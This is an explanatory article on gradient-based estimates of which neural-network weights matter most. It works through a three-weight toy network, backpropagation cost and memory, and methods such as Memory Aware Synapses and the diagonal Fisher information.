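# Gradient-Based Parameter Sensitivity: Estimating Which Weights Matter Most to a Neural Network's Output

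## What it means for a weight to matter

The sensitivity of a neural network to one of its weights is how much the network's output changes when that weight changes slightly. Weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers that the network's behaviour depends on, and training sets them through small corrections over many examples. A small network has a few thousand weights, and the largest language models have trillions. Most have almost no effect alone, a few have an enormous effect, and a weight's size is a poor guide to how much it matters. Researchers therefore give each weight an importance score to rank them. Gradient-based scores are among the fastest to compute because one backward pass, a calculation that runs from the network's output back towards its input, produces a number for every weight at once.

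People rank weights by importance for different reasons. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network produces its outputs, want to know which weights take part in a given computation. Someone teaching a trained network a second task wants to avoid changing the weights the first task depends on. Someone adapting a large model with little compute wants to pick a small set of weights to train. Engineers who need a smaller or faster network want to find weights they can remove.

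### The network as a function

A neural network computes an output f(x; θ) from an input x and the list of all its weights, θ (theta). In an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values and the output is a score for each category. In a language model, x is a sequence of text tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Studying sensitivity means holding the input fixed and varying the weights, the reverse of ordinary use.

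A neural network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without nonlinear functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

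Training needs one more function, the loss, which measures how wrong the output is as a single number. For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little way down its slope. One can take the gradient of the output in the same way.

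One way to find out whether a weight matters is to change it slightly and see how far the output moves, which measures sensitivity. Another is deletion, also called ablation, which means setting the weight to zero and seeing what changes. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) scores each weight by its "saliency", the change in the training objective that deleting the weight causes. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares that change, so a deletion that reduces the error counts as much as one that increases it by the same amount. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) uses small changes instead of deletion and measures their effect on the output rather than the loss. All three papers call their score importance or something similar, but the scores can rank the same weights quite differently.

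### Three weights, measured by brute force

A network with three weights is enough to show the disagreement:

f = w2·ReLU(w1·x) + w3·x

The input x reaches the output f by two routes. The first multiplies x by w1, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by w2. The second multiplies x by w3. The output is the sum of the two results. If x = 2, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 3 and w3 = −1, the first route contributes 3 · ReLU(0.5 · 2) = 3 and the second contributes −1 · 2 = −2, so f = 1.

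Brute force means changing one weight, recomputing f, restoring the weight, and then doing the same for the other two. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 gives f = 3·1.02 − 2 = 1.06, a change of 0.06. Setting w1 to zero gives f = 0 − 2 = −2, a change of −3.

| Weight | Value | Change in f when the weight rises by 0.01 | Change in f on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.5 | +0.06 | −3 |
| w2 | 3 | +0.01 | −3 |
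| w3 | −1 | +0.02 | +2 |

w1 matters most when each weight is nudged, followed by w3 and then w2. When each weight is deleted instead, w1 and w2 tie for first and w3 comes last. Both rankings are correct. Nudging w2 has little effect because it multiplies an activation of only 1. Deleting w2 has a large effect because it changes the weight from 3 to 0, which is 300 times the size of the nudge.

The sign of each effect also matters. Deleting w3 raises the output, so a ranking by signed effect puts w3 at the opposite end from w1 and w2, while a ranking by absolute size puts it just behind them.

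A nudge can also be proportional to the weight. Raising each weight by 1 percent of its own value, instead of a fixed 0.01, changes f by 0.03 for w1, 0.03 for w2 and −0.02 for w3, which ranks the weights in the same order as deletion did. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, prefer proportional changes for large language models, where typical weight sizes vary widely between layers and a fixed step is tiny for one weight and drastic for another.

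How much a weight matters also depends on whether we measure its effect on the output or on the loss. Suppose the correct answer for x = 2 is 1 and the loss is the squared error. The network's output is exactly right, so the loss is 0. Raising w1 by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.0036, and raising it by half as much increases the loss to only 0.0009. The effect shrinks faster than the change in w1, which means that the slope of the loss is zero, although the output responds to w1 as strongly as before. Aljundi and colleagues give this as a reason for scoring the output, because a trained network sits near a minimum of its loss, where the slopes are close to zero. Scoring the output also requires no correct answers, so it can use any unlabelled data.

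### The kind of change decides the answer

In real language models, some weights show a far wider gap between the effects of different kinds of change than those in the toy network. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight can raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about a thousandfold. Llama-7B has one such "super weight", and without it the model produces no meaningful text. Apple, where most of the team worked, reports that deleting thousands of other unusually large weights from the same model does only slight damage, even though some of them are larger than the super weight.

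A weight can be essential to a model's output without being a good one to train. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights. Deleting its super weights multiplied perplexity by 3,663. They then froze everything except the 100 largest weights and trained those on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to 25.30%, about what guessing would give, and training 8,192 of the largest weights did no better. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights, excluding super weights, in the layers that contain most of the super weights raised accuracy to 64.18%.

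The comparison is imperfect because the 100 largest weights include many besides the handful whose deletion ruins the model. Size alone does not identify that handful either. In five further models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted weights picked by size and saw no measurable effect. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a weight has a single importance for all purposes, since a weight can be indispensable at its present value and still be a poor choice to modify.

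Datta and colleagues found a less extreme version of the same fragility. They ranked the 3 billion weights of LLaMA3.2-3B by the product of each weight and its gradient. Deleting about 1,500 weights at the extremes of that ranking, roughly one in two million, brought performance on most of their coding, mathematics and common-sense tests close to zero. Performance fell much more slowly when they deleted weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone.

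### So do the inputs

If the input to the three-weight network is x = −2 instead of 2, then w1·x = −1, ReLU outputs 0, and f = 0 + 2 = 2. Nudging or deleting either w1 or w2 doesn't change f, because ReLU's output stays 0. Only w3 still has an effect. Nudging it changes f by −0.02, and deleting it changes f by −2.

A score is therefore specific to one input or to the set of inputs it is averaged over, and the choice of set can change the ranking. Deletion ranks w3 last on x = 2 alone. When the size of the deletion effect is averaged over x = 2 and x = −2, w3 ranks first with a score of 2, while w1 and w2 each score 1.5.

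*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a large network does not appear to use all its weights on every input. One reason is that a ReLU may be off. Another is that a group of weights may respond only to a particular pattern in the activations and contribute zero when that pattern is absent. If a weight is unused on some input, deleting all or part of it there should not change the output.

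Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, made this measurement on small but real language models. They ran each model twice on the same text, once intact and once with a single weight set to zero, and compared the predictions at every position. One model had been trained on Python code under a constraint that forced about 99% of its weights to zero. In that model, one of the remaining weights mattered at the words "import" and "from" and almost nowhere else. Restoring the weight only at those two words undid all the damage from deleting it, while restoring it everywhere else undid none.

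Only about 15% of that model's nonzero weights had a short description that held up on fresh text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with no such constraint. The weights' effects on cross-entropy ranged over four orders of magnitude, from above 0.001 to below a millionth, where numerical noise swamps the measurement.

At the other extreme are weights that stand out on everything. Subramanian and colleagues fed OLMo-1B 1,000 random passages and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the activations. Across all the passages 58 weights turned up, and 9 of them did so every single time. The next most regular weight appeared in 63% of passages. (These are spikes and not deletion effects, so they show which weights are conspicuous on every input, and only indirectly which are essential.)

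A weight's score depends on the inputs used to compute it, so choosing the inputs is part of choosing the score. Aljundi and colleagues treat this as an advantage. A surveillance camera fixed to one wall always records the same kind of scene, so a network that processes its images doesn't need to remember how to handle other conditions. Scores computed on that camera's images identify the weights worth protecting and leave the rest free for new tasks. But a weight that scores near zero may still matter for inputs outside the sample.

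### The cost of one weight at a time

Brute force is simple and, for the change it tests, exact up to numerical noise, but it is slow. Scoring M weights takes one run of the unchanged network and one run of each of the M altered copies. Le Cun and colleagues dismissed this method as prohibitively laborious for a digit-recognition network with 2,578 weights. Testing each weight once on the network's roughly 9,300 training images would take about 24 million runs.

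Suppose a run takes 10 milliseconds. Testing every weight in a billion-weight model on one input would then take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. A thousand machines would cut that to under three hours, but averaging over a thousand inputs would bring it back to 116 days. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). At the same optimistic speed, testing them all on one input would take one machine about 890 years. Many of those runs would also show an effect of exactly zero, because Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts (Xinhua, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026), which sends each token through only some of its weights.

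Testing combinations of weights is even less practical. Molchanov and colleagues tested deleting every subset of the 16 filters (groups of weights that work together) in the first layer of a small image classifier. There were 65,536 subsets, and they judged the method impractical for several layers or a larger network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested weights one at a time in models that are tiny by current standards, and still relied on samples.

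For small nudges, the reruns are unnecessary. Dividing the three nudge effects in the table by 0.01 gives 6, 1 and 2, the slopes of f with respect to w1, w2 and w3 at x = 2. Together these slopes form the gradient, and a single backward pass computes all of them without changing any weight.

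## How one backward pass scores every weight

Multiplying each slope of the three-weight network (6, 1 and 2) by a proposed change to its weight predicts the change in the output. Gradient methods do the same for every weight of a large network. They depend on these predictions being good and on the slopes requiring little computation.

### The first-order approximation

Let θ be the list of weights, δ a list of changes (one per weight), and gᵢ the slope of f with respect to weight i. A Taylor series, which writes a smooth function near a point as a sum of simpler terms, gives

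f(θ + δ) = f(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + …

The numbers hᵢⱼ are second derivatives: how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. Where i and j are the same weight, the term measures curvature, the bending of f as that one weight moves. Where they differ, the term measures an interaction, the part of a joint change's effect that the separate effects don't add up to. The dots stand for terms that multiply three or more changes together. The first-order approximation keeps only the first sum:

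f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

If only weight i changes, the sum has one term and the output changes by about gᵢδᵢ. Dividing the size of the output change by the size of the weight change gives approximately |gᵢ|, the effect on the output per unit of change in weight i. Aljundi and colleagues start from this equation and use the size of the gradient, averaged over inputs, as their importance score.

Every neglected term contains a product of at least two changes, so making all the changes ten times smaller makes the first sum ten times smaller and the neglected terms at least a hundred times smaller. Datta and colleagues state the same bound for proportional changes. If each weight changes by a small fraction of its value, the error of the estimate shrinks with the square of those fractions.

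In the toy network, raising both w1 and w2 by 0.01 gives f = 3.01 · 1.02 − 2 = 1.0702, a rise of 0.0702. The first-order prediction is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07. The error of 0.0002 comes from the interaction between the two weights. Changing one weight at a time left no error, because f is linear in each weight separately as long as the ReLU stays on.

### The backward pass through one layer

In a fully connected layer, a separate weight links each input to each output. With input activations a, a matrix of weights W and a nonlinear function φ, the layer computes

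zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼaⱼ, output i = φ(zᵢ)

Wᵢⱼ is the weight that links input j to output i. Changing it by δ changes zᵢ by aⱼδ and leaves every other z in the layer alone. So if dᵢ is the slope of f with respect to zᵢ, the slope of f with respect to the weight is

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = dᵢaⱼ

For the whole matrix this is an outer product, a table whose entries each multiply one number from d by one number from a. With a = (2, 0, 1) and d = (3, −1), the six weights of the layer have these gradients:

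| | a₁ = 2 | a₂ = 0 | a₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| d₂ = −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The middle column is zero because the weights in it multiply an activation of 0, so changing them slightly changes nothing.

The forward pass already computes a, so it only has to store it. The backward pass computes d, starting at the network's output, where d follows directly from the definition of f. To move back one layer, it first computes the slope of f with respect to each of the earlier layer's outputs. Output j of the earlier layer is input j of the later layer and feeds every z there, so this slope is Σᵢ Wᵢⱼdᵢ, where W and d belong to the later layer. Multiplying this sum by the slope of φ gives d for the earlier layer. If φ is ReLU, its slope is 1 for a positive z and 0 for a negative one, so d is either the sum itself or 0.

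*How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, derives these equations in full and calls d the "error". It also explains that a weight tends to have a small gradient if its input activation is near zero, or if the neuron it feeds has saturated, meaning that φ is almost flat there. The chapter describes such weights as learning slowly during training. In a sensitivity ranking, they come near the bottom.

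A language model applies each weight matrix at every token position, so a single weight has an a and a d for each token. Its gradient is the sum of a × d over all positions (derivation in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, 2026). If a weight pushes the output up at one token and down at another, these effects can cancel in the sum and leave a small gradient.

Researchers also use the two factors directly. *Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) scores the weights of language models that also process images. It estimates how far the whole output moves when one weight changes by multiplying the size of the change, the input activation, and the length of the vector of slopes of all outputs with respect to zᵢ. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) uses the factors to compute the overall size of a layer's gradient for each training example without building the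 gradient matrix. The sum of the squared gradients equals the sum of the squared d's times the sum of the squared a's. In the example above, that is 10 × 5 = 50, which matches the sum of the six squared entries in the table.

### The three-weight network by hand

The backward pass takes only a few steps for the toy network f = w2·ReLU(w1·x) + w3·x, with x = 2, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 3 and w3 = −1.

| Pass | Step | Calculation | Result |
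|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Input to the ReLU | 0.5 · 2 | 1 |
| Forward | Output of the ReLU | ReLU(1) | 1 |
| Forward | Network output f | 3 · 1 − 1 · 2 | 1 |
| Backward | Signal at f | slope of f with respect to itself | 1 |
| Backward | **Gradient of w2** | signal 1 · ReLU output 1 | **1** |
| Backward | **Gradient of w3** | signal 1 · x | **2** |
| Backward | Signal at the ReLU's output | signal 1 · w2 | 3 |
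| Backward | Signal at the ReLU's input | 3 · slope of ReLU, which is 1 | 3 |
| Backward | **Gradient of w1** | signal 3 · x | **6** |

Multiplying the three gradients by 0.01 gives 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02, exactly the changes that brute force found. At x = −2, where the ReLU is off, the same steps give gradients of 0, 0 and −2, which also match the brute-force results.

The procedure for a network of any size, averaged over a sample of inputs, is short:

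```
score[l] = matrix of zeros for every layer l

for each input x in the sample:

    a[0] = x                              # forward pass
    for l = 1 to L:
        z[l] = W[l] @ a[l-1]              # store z[l] and a[l-1]
        a[l] = phi(z[l])
    f = one number computed from a[L]

    s = slope of f with respect to a[L]   # backward pass
    for l = L down to 1:
        d = s * phi_slope(z[l])
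        score[l] += abs(outer(d, a[l-1]))
        s = transpose(W[l]) @ d

divide every score by the number of inputs
```

Here @ multiplies a matrix by a vector, and * multiplies two lists entry by entry. Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each z. A bias acts like a weight whose input activation is always 1, so its gradient is d. In practice, software libraries record the operations of the forward pass and derive the backward pass from them, so people rarely write the backward loop by hand.

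### Why the cost is about three forward passes

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. The 4,096 weights that feed one output affect the rest of the network only through that output's z, and the later layers respond to a change in z in the same way whichever weight caused it. Testing these weights one at a time therefore repeats the same downstream calculation 4,096 times. The backward pass calculates the response to a change in z once, as d, and then needs one multiplication per weight. It calculates d from the next layer's d, so it doesn't repeat the later layers' calculations either.

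The saving also applies outside neural networks. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, illustrates it with the product of n numbers, where the slope with respect to each number is the product of all the others. For 1,000 numbers, computing each slope separately takes almost a million multiplications. A backward pass takes two multiplications for each one in the forward calculation, so computing the product and all its slopes takes about 3,000 in total.

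If a program computes a function in T elementary operations, another program can compute the function and its whole gradient in at most C·T operations, where C doesn't depend on the function or on n, the number of entries in the gradient. Until K. V. Kim, Nesterov and B. V. Cherkassky proved this in the 1980s, it seemed almost obvious, according to Gasnikov and colleagues, that the gradient must take n times as much computation as the function. The theorem requires that each elementary operation has a derivative that takes little computation. It doesn't apply when part of the calculation is a physical measurement or a call to outside software, because the backward pass has no operations to retrace there.

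Published values for the constant differ. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a typical value of 4 to 5, while *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, gives 2 to 3, with a guaranteed ceiling of 6. These figures are for programs in general, but neural networks spend nearly all their time multiplying matrices, which makes a direct count possible.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* about training large models, counts these operations. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. The backward pass takes two operations to build the outer product and two more to carry the signal back to the previous layer, which brings the total to six per weight per token. The products inside attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information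 from different tokens, also take three times as many operations in total as in the forward pass, even though they involve no weights.

Epoch AI, a research group, reached the same 2:1 ratio of backward to forward work and checked it by profiling small networks. The first layer is an exception because it has no earlier layer to send a signal to, so its backward step takes only as much work as its forward step. Scoring adds two operations per weight for each input, one to take an absolute value and one to add it to a running total. That is as much work as a whole forward pass for a simple network that takes one list of numbers per input, but it is negligible for a language model processing a thousand tokens.

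If one run of a billion-weight model takes 10 milliseconds, scoring all its weights on one input therefore takes about 30 milliseconds, while brute force would take 116 days. For the digit-recognition network of Le Cun and colleagues, scoring every weight in one pass over the training images takes about as much computation as 28,000 runs, compared with 24 million by brute force.

The backward pass also doesn't require choosing a nudge size, because it computes the slopes from their formulas. With brute force, if the nudge is too small, rounding errors drown out its effect, and if it is too large, the network's output no longer changes in proportion to it. The backward pass is still subject to ordinary rounding errors.

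No comparable shortcut exists for the full set of second derivatives. A network with n weights has n² of them, or a billion billion for a billion weights, and the standard methods take on the order of n times as long as computing the function itself. Le Cun and colleagues' network of some 2,600 weights had about 6.5 million second derivatives, and they kept only the curvature terms, which took about as much computation as a gradient.

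### Memory

The backward pass saves time but requires more memory. It needs the activations of every layer, so the computer has to keep them from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches the layer that produced them. In ordinary use, the network runs only forward, so the computer can discard most activations as it goes.

How To Scale Your Model gives an example of a model with 64 layers and 8,192 activations per token in each layer. Storing about 20 intermediate results per layer, at two bytes a number, takes 84 terabytes for a training batch of 4 million tokens. That is about 21 megabytes per token, so scoring the weights on a 1,000-token passage would take 21 gigabytes, plus memory for the model and a gradient of the same size.

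Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Keeping just the input to each layer would cut the 84 terabytes to about 4, but would add roughly one forward pass of computation.

### What the method assumes

The gradient itself is an exact slope. Reading it as a measure of how much a weight matters takes several assumptions.

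- The output has a slope at the current weights. ReLU has a corner at zero, where the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. If w1 were 0 in the toy network, raising it by 0.01 would change f by 0.06, and lowering it by 0.01 would change nothing, so no single number could be right. Libraries return a number anyway. Gasnikov and colleagues report that what they return at such points is good enough to prove that training converges, but that it need not be a true slope of the function in any standard sense. An input that lands exactly on a corner is rare, so this seldom matters for a score averaged over many inputs.

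- The change is small. The slope describes the network at its present weights, and a large change can move it somewhere with different slopes. Lowering w1 by 1 would change f by −6 if the slope held all the way, but the ReLU switches off halfway and the real change is −3.

- Only one weight changes. The first-order estimate for several weights is the sum of their separate estimates, which leaves out interactions. Sizes without signs don't even give that sum. Hwang and colleagues derive their formula for a single weight and show that for many weights, adding up the scores gives only an upper limit on the first-order shift, because changes in opposite directions can cancel.

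- The inputs resemble the ones that matter. Finding such inputs can take some ingenuity. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, improved networks by random mutation instead of ordinary training, and wanted mutations that wouldn't wreck what a network could already do. They saved inputs that each network met during its own trial runs, computed the sensitivity of its outputs on those, and made the mutations smaller for the more sensitive weights. Hwang and colleagues had no access to the data their models were trained on, which companies often keep private. They fed the models random tokens and used the text that the models generated as the sample.

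- There is one number to differentiate. The backward pass starts from a single f, but a classifier has an output for every category, and a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 outputs at every position. Getting the slopes of all of them separately takes one backward pass each, as Aljundi and colleagues point out, which brings back much of the cost that the method was supposed to remove.

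## Reducing many outputs to one number

A network with several outputs has several slopes for each weight, one per output. The Jacobian is the table of all these slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Write Jₖᵢ for the slope of output k with respect to weight i. If weight i changes by a small amount δ, output k changes by about Jₖᵢδ, and the list of outputs as a whole moves a distance of about |δ| times the length of column i:

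‖Jᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ Jₖᵢ²)

This length is the Jacobian column norm. For a weight with slopes of 5 and −5 on two outputs, the norm is √50, or about 7.07, so raising the weight by 0.01 moves the output vector by about 0.07. Tartaglione, Lepsøy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks via Sensitivity-Driven Regularization*, instead average the absolute values of the slopes or use only the slope of the output for the correct category. The second method takes a single backward pass but requires labels.

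Computing the exact column norm takes one backward pass per output. This is practical for a classifier with 10 categories, where scoring an input takes about as much computation as 21 forward passes. For a language model with 32,000 outputs at each of 1,000 positions, it would take about a week per passage at 20 milliseconds per backward pass. The usual shortcuts replace the list of outputs with a single number and differentiate that number, which introduces some error.

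### The squared length of the output

Aljundi and colleagues developed their method, Memory Aware Synapses, for continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another without access to the earlier data. A network that simply trains on the new task tends to lose the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their single number is the squared length of the output vector, Σₖ fₖ². By the chain rule, its slope with respect to weight i is

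gᵢ = 2 Σₖ fₖJₖᵢ

so each output's slope counts in proportion to the output's own value. The importance score Ωᵢ is the size of gᵢ averaged over the inputs, which takes one backward pass per input. While the network learns a new task, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the previous task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. The pull is stronger for weights with higher scores, so a weight with a score near zero moves freely. After each task, the new scores are added to the old ones.

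Aljundi and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. They trained it further on pairs of tasks in sequence, using datasets of indoor scenes, bird species and flower species. Their comparison included ordinary training with no protection against forgetting and Synaptic Intelligence, which scores weights during training.

| Sequence | Points lost on first task, no protection | Synaptic Intelligence | Memory Aware Synapses | Accuracy on second task, no protection | Memory Aware Synapses |
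|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, then scenes | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Scenes, then birds | 9.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| Flowers, then birds | 13.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| Flowers, then scenes | 7.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Protecting the old task lowered performance on the new one by up to 3.4 points. In a longer sequence of eight tasks, which added cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers, average forgetting was 0.49% and average accuracy was 2% higher than with Synaptic Intelligence.

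The same paper also reports the most direct test of the shortcut. On the two sequences that start with flowers, the scores were computed both with a separate backward pass for every output and with the squared length of the output. Average forgetting was 0.51% (± 0.19) with separate passes and 0.47% (± 0.12) with the shortcut, so the shortcut did no harm for this purpose. But forgetting was so low in both cases that there was little room for a difference to show, and the test didn't compare how the two scores rank individual weights.

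Scores from unlabelled test images protected the old tasks about as well as scores from the training images. In another run of the eight-task sequence, the team computed the flower scores on a single species, the Krishna Kamal. Accuracy on that species fell by 2%, compared with 8% for the whole flower dataset. Accuracy on the last task rose from 69% to 84% because more weights were free to change.

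A variant that takes less computation treats each layer as a small network and differentiates the squared length of that layer's output. With ReLU, the gradient for a weight is then twice the product of the activations at its two ends, so the variant needs no backward pass. The formula resembles Hebb's rule from neuroscience, under which connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. In the two-task experiments, forgetting averaged about 3% with this variant and 1% with the full method.

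### What the squared length misses

The squared length can stay constant while the outputs change. Lowering w3 from −1 to −1.5 in the three-weight network at x = 2 makes the two routes cancel, so f = 3 − 3 = 0. The slopes of f are still 6, 1 and 2, but the slope of f² is 2f times the slope of f, which is 0 for all three weights. On this input, Memory Aware Synapses would give every weight a score of zero, although changing w1 by 0.01 still changes the output by 0.06.

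With more than one output, the score can be zero even when the outputs are not. Suppose a classifier's two outputs are both 1, and their slopes with respect to a weight are 5 and −5. The score is 2 · |1 · 5 + 1 · (−5)| = 0, while the column norm is about 7.07. Raising the weight by 0.01 changes the outputs from (1, 1) to (1.05, 0.95). The squared length rises only from 2 to 2.005, but the classifier, which had the two categories tied, now scores the first one higher.

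A score of exactly zero is very unlikely, especially after averaging over inputs. But the score is low for any weight that mainly changes the direction of the output vector and high for one that mainly changes its length, although a change in direction can matter more for the prediction.

The score can also change when the predictions don't. Most classifiers convert their raw outputs, the logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to both logits in the example therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the score of a weight with slopes of 5 and −4 from 2 to 22. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, points out this defect and notes that the published code for Memory Aware Synapses uses logits, whereas the description in the method's original paper suggests probabilities.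 In his experiments, the choice made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 97.2% with logits and 97.3% with probabilities on one benchmark, and 73.9% and 73.7% on another.

### Random signs

Another way to get one number from many outputs is to give each output a random sign and add them up. If the signs are vₖ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the slope of the signed sum with respect to weight i is Σₖ vₖJₖᵢ. Its square is

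(Σₖ vₖJₖᵢ)² = Σₖ Jₖᵢ² + Σₖ≠ₗ vₖvₗJₖᵢJₗᵢ

The first sum on the right is the squared column norm. Each term in the second contains the product of two independent signs, which is as often +1 as −1, so the second sum averages to zero. One backward pass therefore gives a number whose average is exactly the squared column norm. For the weight with slopes of 5 and −5, there are four possible draws:

| Signs | Slope of the signed sum | Squared |
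|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0 | 0 |
| +, − | 10 | 100 |
| −, + | −10 | 100 |
| −, − | 0 | 0 |

The mean is 50, and its square root, 7.07, is the column norm. The method doesn't use the output values, so it also works when f = 0. The three-weight network has only one output, so its squared slopes are 36, 1 and 4 whichever sign that output gets.

A single draw is noisy. In the example, it gives either 0 or 100, never 50. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) shows that averaging several draws shrinks the relative error of such estimates in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws. Here the standard deviation of one draw equals the mean, so 100 draws reduce the relative error to about 10%. Averaging over many inputs, each with its own signs, has a similar effect.

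Random numbers from a normal distribution would also give the right average, but with more noise. *ROAD* (2026) explains that the square of a random sign is always 1, so the first sum in the formula stays fixed, while the squares of normally distributed numbers vary and make that sum fluctuate. In the example, normally distributed numbers would raise the standard deviation from 50 to about 71.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, traces the idea to Girard and Hutchinson, who in 1989 used random vectors to estimate the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries without writing out the matrix. Later work extended the method to individual diagonal entries. The squared column norms are the diagonal entries of JᵀJ, which has a row and a column for every weight and would be far too large to store.

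Random signs also make it possible to process inputs in batches. Memory Aware Synapses requires the size of the gradient on each input separately, but deep-learning libraries normally return only the gradient summed over a batch. If every output of every input gets an independent random sign, the terms that mix two inputs also average to zero, so one backward pass on the signed sum for a whole batch estimates the sum of the squared column norms over that batch.

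### The Fisher information

The column norm treats all changes in the outputs alike. For a classifier or a language model, what usually matters is how far the predicted probabilities move. The diagonal Fisher information measures this. For each input x, draw a label y from the model's own predicted probabilities p(y|x), take the slope of log p(y|x) with respect to weight i, and square it. The diagonal Fisher information is the average over labels and inputs:

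Fᵢ = average over x, and over y drawn from p(y|x), of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)²

The diagonal Fisher information keeps one number per weight, Fᵢ, from the full Fisher information matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. Fᵢ measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to small changes in weight i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Changing weight i by a small δ produces a divergence of about ½Fᵢδ² between the old predictions and the new, and this approximation becomes exact in the limit as δ goes to zero.

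With a softmax, a weight's Fisher information can also be computed from the Jacobian. The slope of log p(y|x) is the slope of label y's logit minus the average slope of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Squaring this and averaging over labels with the same weights gives the variance of the slopes. For example, if there are two labels with equal logits, each has a probability of one half, and a weight with slopes of 5 and −5 has a Fisher information of 25. A weight with slopes of 5 and 5 has a Fisher information of 0, because raising both logits equally leaves the prediction unchanged. The column norm is 7.07 for both weights.

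The Fisher information falls when the model is confident. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the weight with slopes of 5 and −5 scores only about 0.1, because even a noticeable change in the logits barely changes probabilities so close to 1 and 0. This is desirable if one cares about the predictions rather than the logits.

Elastic Weight Consolidation (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) uses the Fisher information, Fᵢ, for continual learning. Its penalty is that of Memory Aware Synapses with Fᵢ in place of Ωᵢ. Computing Fᵢ exactly takes one backward pass per category per input, so the computation again grows with the number of outputs, as Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) note in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*. Drawing a single label for each input needs only one backward pass for that input and gives the right value on average.

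For a confident model, though, nearly all of the Fisher information comes from rare draws, which a small sample may miss. In the example with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, 999 draws in 1,000 give a squared slope of 0.0001, and the remaining one gives about 99.8. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, derive bounds on the variance of two popular random estimators and conclude that this variance is too important to neglect.

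### Labels from the model or from the dataset

Many programs skip the drawing of labels and use the correct label from the dataset instead. The result is known as the empirical Fisher. The name suggests an estimate of the Fisher information from data, but Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that it is no such thing, because a dataset label is not a sample from the model's predictions. (Some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the version with labels from the model, which adds to the confusion.)

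The output of the three-weight network can be treated as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1, which corresponds to training with squared error. Averaging over labels from this distribution gives Fisher scores equal to the squared slopes, 36, 1 and 4. The empirical Fisher multiplies these scores by the squared error on the dataset label. If the label is 1, the error is 0 and so are all three scores. If the label is 4, the error is 3 and the scores are 324, 9 and 36. On one input, the weights keep the same order unless the error is 0, but over many inputs the empirical scores depend mostly on the examples that the network gets wrong.

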